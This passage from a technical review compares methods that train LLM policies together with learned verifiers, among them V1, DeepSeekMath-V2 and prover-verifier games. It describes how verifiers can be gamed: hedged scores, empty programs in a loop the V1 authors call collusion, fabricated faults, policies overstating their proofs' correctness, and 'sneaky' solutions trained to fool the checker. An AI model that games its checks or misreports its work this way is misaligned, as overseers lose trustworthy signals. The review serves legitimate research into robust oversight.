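where π(y) is the probability that the selector gives to the text and π₀(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model. This logarithm is a sum over the words or word fragments in the solution, so each one gets its own reward.

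The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME updates the selector and the policy. An exact check marks each of the policy's solutions right or wrong, and PRIME keeps only the problems that have both right and wrong solutions. It then trains the selector to predict those labels, and rewards the policy using both the selector's scores and the exact check.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* points out a weakness in such methods. The labels constrain only the total score, not how it is divided among the steps. Scoring a two-step solution 2 and −1 gives the same total as scoring it −1 and 2, so both fit the label equally well even though they reward different steps.

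### V1: hedged scores and empty programs

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model with 4 billion parameters to write programs and to compare pairs of them. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. When the model acts as the selector, it scores both programs in a pair, and its reward depends on how closely the scores match the test results. *V1* describes two ways this training can collapse.

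In what they call the safe bet collapse, the selector gives every program a middling score, such as 0.5. Suppose the reward for a score v is 1 − |v − y|, where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. If the selector thinks a program has a probability q of being correct, its expected reward is

q·v + (1 − q)·(1 − v)

At q = 0.5, every score has the same expected reward, so a selector that can't yet judge programs loses nothing by always answering 0.5. At q = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7 for a score of 1 and 0.5 for a score of 0.5. A selector that had learned to judge programs would therefore do better by giving scores closer to 0 or 1, but one that always gives the same score may never learn to judge them.

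Their rule gives no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the true value. A selector that is guessing therefore gets nothing for a score of 0.5, but an average reward of 0.5 for a score of 1. This encourages the selector to commit, but also to give confident scores even when it is guessing, so developers shouldn't read its scores as probabilities.

In the empty-solution loop, the model writes empty or trivially wrong programs because they are easy to judge. The selector scores them near 0 and gets a high reward for being right. The model gets no reward for writing them, since the tests determine that part of its reward. Training on easy judgements can still affect what the model writes, probably because the same parameters write and judge the programs. The paper calls this collusion, but it doesn't fit the definition used here because the selector correctly rejects the programs.

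Training the selector only on pairs that contain at least one correct program is meant to prevent the loop. If every program is empty, the selector gets no reward. The rule also increases the share of correct programs the selector sees. If half the programs are correct and the pairs are random, two thirds of the programs in the remaining pairs are correct, so accepting everything would earn an average reward of 0.67.

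### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the grader

Mathematical proofs often have no final number to check, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a generative selector to list a proof's faults and predict its grade, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between the predicted and expert grades.

The selector can earn this reward in full without identifying the real error. For example, if experts gave a proof 0 because of a gap in its third step, the selector could predict 0 but report a nonexistent error in the first step. A policy that followed this feedback would then change a sound step and leave the gap.

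To close the loophole, the researchers trained a meta-verifier, a model that grades the selector's assessments. Experts first graded a set of assessments on whether the faults existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The selector's reward became

format × grade accuracy × meta-verifier's grade

An assessment that invents an error now gets no reward if the meta-verifier scores it 0. On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the selector predicted grades as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier provided both the reward and these quality scores, so part of the increase may come from the selector learning what the meta-verifier scores highly, rather than from better assessments. Expert grades for the new assessments would be better evidence.

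The policy also had to assess its own proofs, because it tended to claim that they were correct even when the selector could easily find flaws. The proof's grade determined 76% of the policy's reward and the quality of the self-assessment the other 24%. If a proof deserves a 0, the policy gets 0.24 for accurately explaining why and nothing for claiming full marks.

As the policy improved, expert grading became slower, so the researchers automated it. The selector assessed each new proof many times, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on whether the reported faults were real. If enough of the assessments with the lowest grade passed this check, the proof received that grade. If no assessment found a real fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced expert labels entirely.

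Repeated checking helps when a fault is hard to see. If one assessment in ten finds it, 64 independent assessments will find it at least once 99.9% of the time. But if the selector can't recognise a kind of fault, every assessment will miss it and the proof will be labelled correct. The policy and selector could then both earn full reward for the same mistake. The risk is greater because each new policy starts from the selector's parameters.

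Expert grading of the final model's proofs suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. With extensive search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues also report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure.

### Prover-verifier games: training a policy to mislead

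A selector can also learn from mistakes designed to fool it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to play two roles on school mathematics problems with known answers. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the selector, and the "sneaky" role was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it.

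In each round of training, the researchers trained a new selector on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from earlier policies, then froze it and trained a new policy against it. The sneaky solutions gave the next selector examples of wrong answers that had fooled the previous one. Ordinary sampling might rarely produce such examples.

To test the selectors, the researchers trained separate policies to fool them. Later selectors generally took longer to fool. Selectors with a hundredth of the policy's training compute resisted every attack after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps tested. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

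When the selector was as large as the policy, further rounds didn't make it more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a policy similar to the selector can more easily predict the selector's mistakes, though poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause. If they are right, designs that use one model for both roles, such as V1 and DeepSeekMath-V2, may be more vulnerable.

The reward for the two roles also mattered. A version that put correctness ahead of persuasion worked less well. The researchers hypothesize that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the selector could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

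Over the rounds, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful solutions. But the policy was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker selector can check. The paper reports stable training without the tax.

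### What do the comparisons isolate?

The designs differ in where the labels come from, which answers the selector learns from and what prevents drift.

| Design | Source of labels | Answers the selector learns from | Main protection against drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A rule and known answers | Current correct solutions and corrupted copies | The rule confirms every positive example |
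| *RL Tango* | Known answers | Current solutions | The exact check dominates the policy's reward |
| *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* | Known answers | Current solutions to problems with mixed results | The exact check is part of the policy's reward |
| Singh and colleagues | Program tests | Current programs, in pairs | Tests alone reward the programs |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts, then automatic checks | Proofs from successive policies | The meta-verifier checks reported faults |
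| Kirchner and colleagues | Known answers | Helpful and sneaky solutions from earlier rounds | Each round starts with a new selector |

None of these experiments compares a continually updated selector with a frozen one trained on the same labelled answers. Cooper's updated selector received new labelled pairs throughout training, while the frozen one received none. The frozen selector might have stayed accurate for longer if it had first learned from the same kind of pairs.

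The comparison in *RL Tango* has a similar problem. It used 1.5-billion-parameter models trained to join the last letters of a list of words, with the policy or the selector frozen in some runs. With a frozen selector, the policy made no progress for 20 steps and ended up less accurate than one trained on the exact check alone. But that selector had only brief training in the output format, so it was inaccurate from the start and had no chance to go out of date.

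In a closer test, Singh and colleagues trained one version of their model to judge its current programs and another to judge programs that the original model had written before training. Tests provided the labels in both cases. The version that judged its current programs did better on all three coding benchmarks, which supports training selectors on fresh answers. However, the benchmarks measured accuracy after the model had written several programs and selected one, so some of the advantage may have come from writing better programs. The result also doesn't show that fresh answers prevent reward hacking, because the selector didn't reward the programs in either version.

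In the prover-verifier games, every selector was frozen while a policy trained against it. Each round used the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of selector training. Only the mixture of solutions changed, yet later selectors were harder to fool. Well-chosen examples can therefore make even a frozen selector more robust.

A direct test would start by training a policy and selector together and saving all the labelled answers. Researchers would then train a new selector on those answers, freeze it and train a new policy against it. If the frozen selector resisted hacking for as long as the updated one, the labels would explain the benefit. If it failed sooner, that would be evidence that continual updating itself helps.

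### What happens where no reliable check exists?

Most of these methods need known answers or tests for every training problem, so they can't replace an exact check. A co-trained selector can still add feedback on individual steps, as in Tango, or choose among answers to new questions, as in V1. Cooper's selector needs the known answer to score a solution, so it can't choose among answers to new questions.

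Rentschler and Roberts' result with few true answers suggests that some domains may need far fewer labels, though it too comes from school mathematics.

DeepSeekMath-V2 relies least on exact checks, since it needs neither final answers nor program tests. It still depends on experts who can agree on whether a proof is valid, at least until automatic labels replace theirs. Experts could also grade essays or advice, but they would probably disagree more often about what counts as a fault. A meta-verifier trained on their grades would learn their preferences along with their knowledge, and none of these experiments tests whether joint training would remain stable with such grades.
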